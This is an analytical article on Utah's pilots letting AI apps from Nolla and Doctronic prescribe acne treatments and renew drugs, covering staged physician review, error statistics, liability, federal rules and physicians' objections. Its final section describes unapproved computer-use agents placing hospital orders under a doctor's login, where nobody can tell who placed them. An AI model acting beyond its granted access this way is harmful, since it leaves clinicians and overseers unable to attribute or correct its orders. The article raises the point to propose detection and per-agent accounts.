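Nolla's pilot began on October 5, 2026. Adults pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their medical history and scan their face from five angles with a phone. The app rates the acne and, if appropriate, issues a prescription within about 15 minutes. It treats only mild to moderate acne and only with drugs applied to the skin. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that severe or complex cases go to a doctor. Patients who need other kinds of drugs or who do not improve also go to a doctor, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

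Starting a drug is a bigger decision than renewing one, because no clinician has already made the diagnosis or chosen the treatment. But a wrong acne cream will usually do much less harm than a wrong blood thinner. Nolla's AI has more freedom than Doctronic's but prescribes from a much safer set of drugs, so its pilot is probably less dangerous.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes Nolla's description of its three stages. Doctronic's agreement has a similar plan with different numbers.

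| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the prescription takes effect | First 100 patients, by two physicians independently | First 250 patients, by one physician |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 patients |
| Review of a sample | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect | 5–10% each month |
| Conditions for moving on | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, written state approval | Measures named, but no pass mark |

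It is unclear whether Nolla's 500 patients include the first 100. Fierce Healthcare describes Doctronic's second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case. If the state has relaxed that requirement, the pilot will produce much less evidence about the AI's first unsupervised decisions.

Nolla's conditions are better designed, because a company with a numerical target cannot decide afterwards that its results were good enough. Doctronic's 91% agreement would not have met Nolla's target. Still, 95% agreement on 100 patients is consistent with a true rate as low as about 89%, so an AI that physicians would correct in one case out of ten could pass.

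### What 100 patients without an error can show

Suppose that physicians review 100 prescriptions and find no serious error. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is therefore

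p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still be 3%, and with none in 500 it could be 0.6%. The table applies the rule to the number of patients at the end of each company's first two stages, taking Nolla's total as 500. Its last two columns show how likely a rare harm is to appear at least once.

| Patients with no serious error | True rate could be as high as | Chance of seeing a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 | Chance of seeing a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 |
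|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% | 22% | 2% |
| 500 (Nolla, second stage) | 0.6% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, second phase) | 0.24% | 71% | 12% |

These numbers are large enough to detect frequent mistakes by an AI, but far too small to rule out rare severe harm. Ruling out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no cases. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. If Doctronic severely harmed one patient in 1,000, it would probably complete its first phase without a case, and would then severely harm about 100 of every 100,000 patients it served.

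The evidence is weaker for individual drugs. Doctronic's first 250 patients are spread over about 190 drugs, so the AI may begin renewing some drugs alone before physicians have reviewed any renewals of those drugs. If only five of the patients take the blood thinner apixaban and all five renewals are correct, the true error rate for apixaban could still be as high as 45%. Correct renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that the AI can safely renew blood thinners, because the questions it must ask and the consequences of missing something are so different.

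The rule also assumes that somebody notices every error. A reviewing physician sees the conversation the AI conducted, so the physician may also miss a symptom the AI never asked about. A patient who bleeds two months after a renewal may go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic, and the company has to report only the harm it learns about. If half of all severe harms went unreported, having no reported severe harms in 500 patients would be compatible with a rate as high as 1.2%, instead of 0.6%.

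Errors take longer to detect in the final phase. If an AI issued 2,000 prescriptions a month and two of them were dangerously wrong, a random 10% sample would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of the two. Reviewers would need three to four months to have an even chance of finding any, and by then the AI would have issued six to eight dangerous prescriptions. Nolla's rule that a physician reviews every side effect should shorten the delay. Doctronic could also shorten it by having physicians review every blood thinner prescription and only a few for allergy tablets, which would use their time better than a random sample.

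### Who is liable

Utah has waived its power to discipline, but under Doctronic's agreement, anyone the AI harms can still seek the usual legal remedies from the company. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the state offices. Fortune reports that the company has malpractice insurance for the AI.

Each renewal may still carry a human prescriber's name. The state promises not to discipline clinicians who let a renewal go out under their name, relying on the AI and without direct contact with the patient. This protects their licenses, but the agreement does not protect them from lawsuits. These clinicians have little control over the decision and should want to know how many renewals carry their name.

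The Office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. For Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It also required that the state receive the terms for review before the launch.

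Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if the state does not notice a problem. But it works poorly for small or hidden harms, such as a patient spending a year on a drug that has stopped helping, because few people will sue over them.

### Federal rules that Utah cannot waive

A state agreement does not change federal law, and both companies are still responsible for getting any federal permission they need. Two sets of federal rules matter here.

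The first concerns software. US law treats software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software that meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must make its recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional review the reasons independently instead of relying mainly on the software. The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026, for example by allowing some software to offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the four conditions remain in the law.

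A tool that advises a doctor and explains its reasons can meet these conditions. An AI that renews a prescription before any professional has seen the case does not appear to meet them, because nobody reviews its reasons before it acts. Nolla's app probably fails even while physicians approve every prescription, because it analyzes photographs of the patient's skin. The FDA has authority over software that falls outside the exemption, but falling outside it does not make the software illegal.

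Doctronic's executives argue that their AI is practicing medicine, which the states regulate. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), some experts reply that it has entered the FDA's jurisdiction, and the executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot therefore depends on the FDA not intervening as well as on Utah's waiver, and the agency could later reverse its position without any new law.

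Federal law also requires that a prescription drug be prescribed by a licensed practitioner. States decide whom to license, but it is unsettled whether they can license software. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let an AI count as a practitioner if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Utah's pilots have state authorization but are not known to have FDA approval or clearance.

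### The physicians' objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. They objected that every refill requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. They had also learned of the pilot only after it began, although the agreement was signed in October 2025, more than two months before the launch.

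The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that the AI asks the questions a doctor would ask, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They could also cancel the pilot at any time. The board was right about consultation, and the state has since set up a joint working group with the board and included board members in planning Nolla's pilot.

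The reply about physician approval is sound for the first phase, but the objection was mainly about what comes later. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, accepts that physicians currently review the renewals but argues that their agreement with the AI does not by itself show that the AI is safe to act alone. A refill request can be when someone discovers that a disease is getting worse, and a physician who sees only the AI's summary may miss this as easily as the AI does. The two would then agree often, but their agreement would not show whether the AI is safe.

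Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, similarly objects to treating renewals as low-risk paperwork. The best reply is that many doctors already do. The Office describes clinics where a covering clinician approves a queue of requests with little individual review, whereas Doctronic's AI asks every patient about side effects. If this is the process the AI would replace, the AI could be safer even with a noticeable error rate. But neither the state nor Doctronic has compared the two. A useful trial would randomly assign requests to the AI or the clinic's usual process and have independent physicians examine the patients afterwards.

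Supporters also point to the harm from missed medication, which the Office puts at around 125,000 US deaths a year. Easier refills could address only part of this harm. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, which would be about 37,500 deaths, but his figure includes patients who cannot afford their drugs. Some of the website's users would also have obtained their refills elsewhere. The possible benefit is still large enough to justify a careful trial.

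Staged permission is a reasonable way to run a prescribing pilot. A simulation cannot show whether real patients answer truthfully or whether a pharmacist catches mistakes, and physicians can stop many errors while the AI is new. But the stages should depend on how dangerous the drug is. The state could let the AI renew antihistamines alone after a few hundred good decisions, but require a physician to approve blood thinner renewals until the AI has made many thousands. Any substantial change to the AI should restart the count.

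### Reading, drafting and signing in hospital records

AI tools connected to hospital record systems generally have less authority than the Utah systems will have in their later stages, most clearly in what they can put into effect without a clinician's signature.

| System | What it can do | Can it issue an order alone? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's link to Epic (September 2026) | Read the record | No |
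| Epic's charting tool for office visits | Draft the note and prepare orders | No, a clinician signs |
| Doctronic, first phase | Recommend a renewal | No, a physician approves |
| Doctronic, later phases | Renew a listed drug | Yes |
| Nolla, first stage | Propose a new acne prescription | No, two physicians approve |
| Nolla, later stages | Prescribe a topical acne drug | Yes |

Epic is the largest supplier of record systems to US hospitals, so its choices will affect far more patients than Utah's pilots will. In October 2026 it was exploring agents for routine visits. If these agents only prepare orders, a clinician will still be responsible for each one, as now. If they also sign the orders, hospitals will face the questions Utah is now working through, but with sicker patients and many more kinds of decisions.

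A read-only tool cannot place a wrong order, but it can still lead a doctor to place one by leaving out an allergy or misreporting a result. A tool that drafts orders carries more risk because the wrong order is already written and the doctor can accept it with one click. Requiring a signature does not reliably stop such errors, since clinicians using an early version of AI Consult often let its harmful advice into their final notes. Hospitals that rely on signatures should occasionally plant errors and measure how many their clinicians catch.

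These limits apply only to agents that the hospital knows about. An agent that works with a mouse and keyboard, like those tested on MedAgentBench's tasks, does not need the hospital to grant it FHIR write access. A busy doctor could run one on a computer where they are already logged in. The record would show the agent's orders as the doctor's own, so after a mistake nobody could easily tell which of them had placed the order, or find the agent's other orders. A hospital could solve this for approved agents by giving each one its own account, with permission only for the actions it needs. To find unapproved agents, it would have to look for signs such as one user opening dozens of charts a minute.
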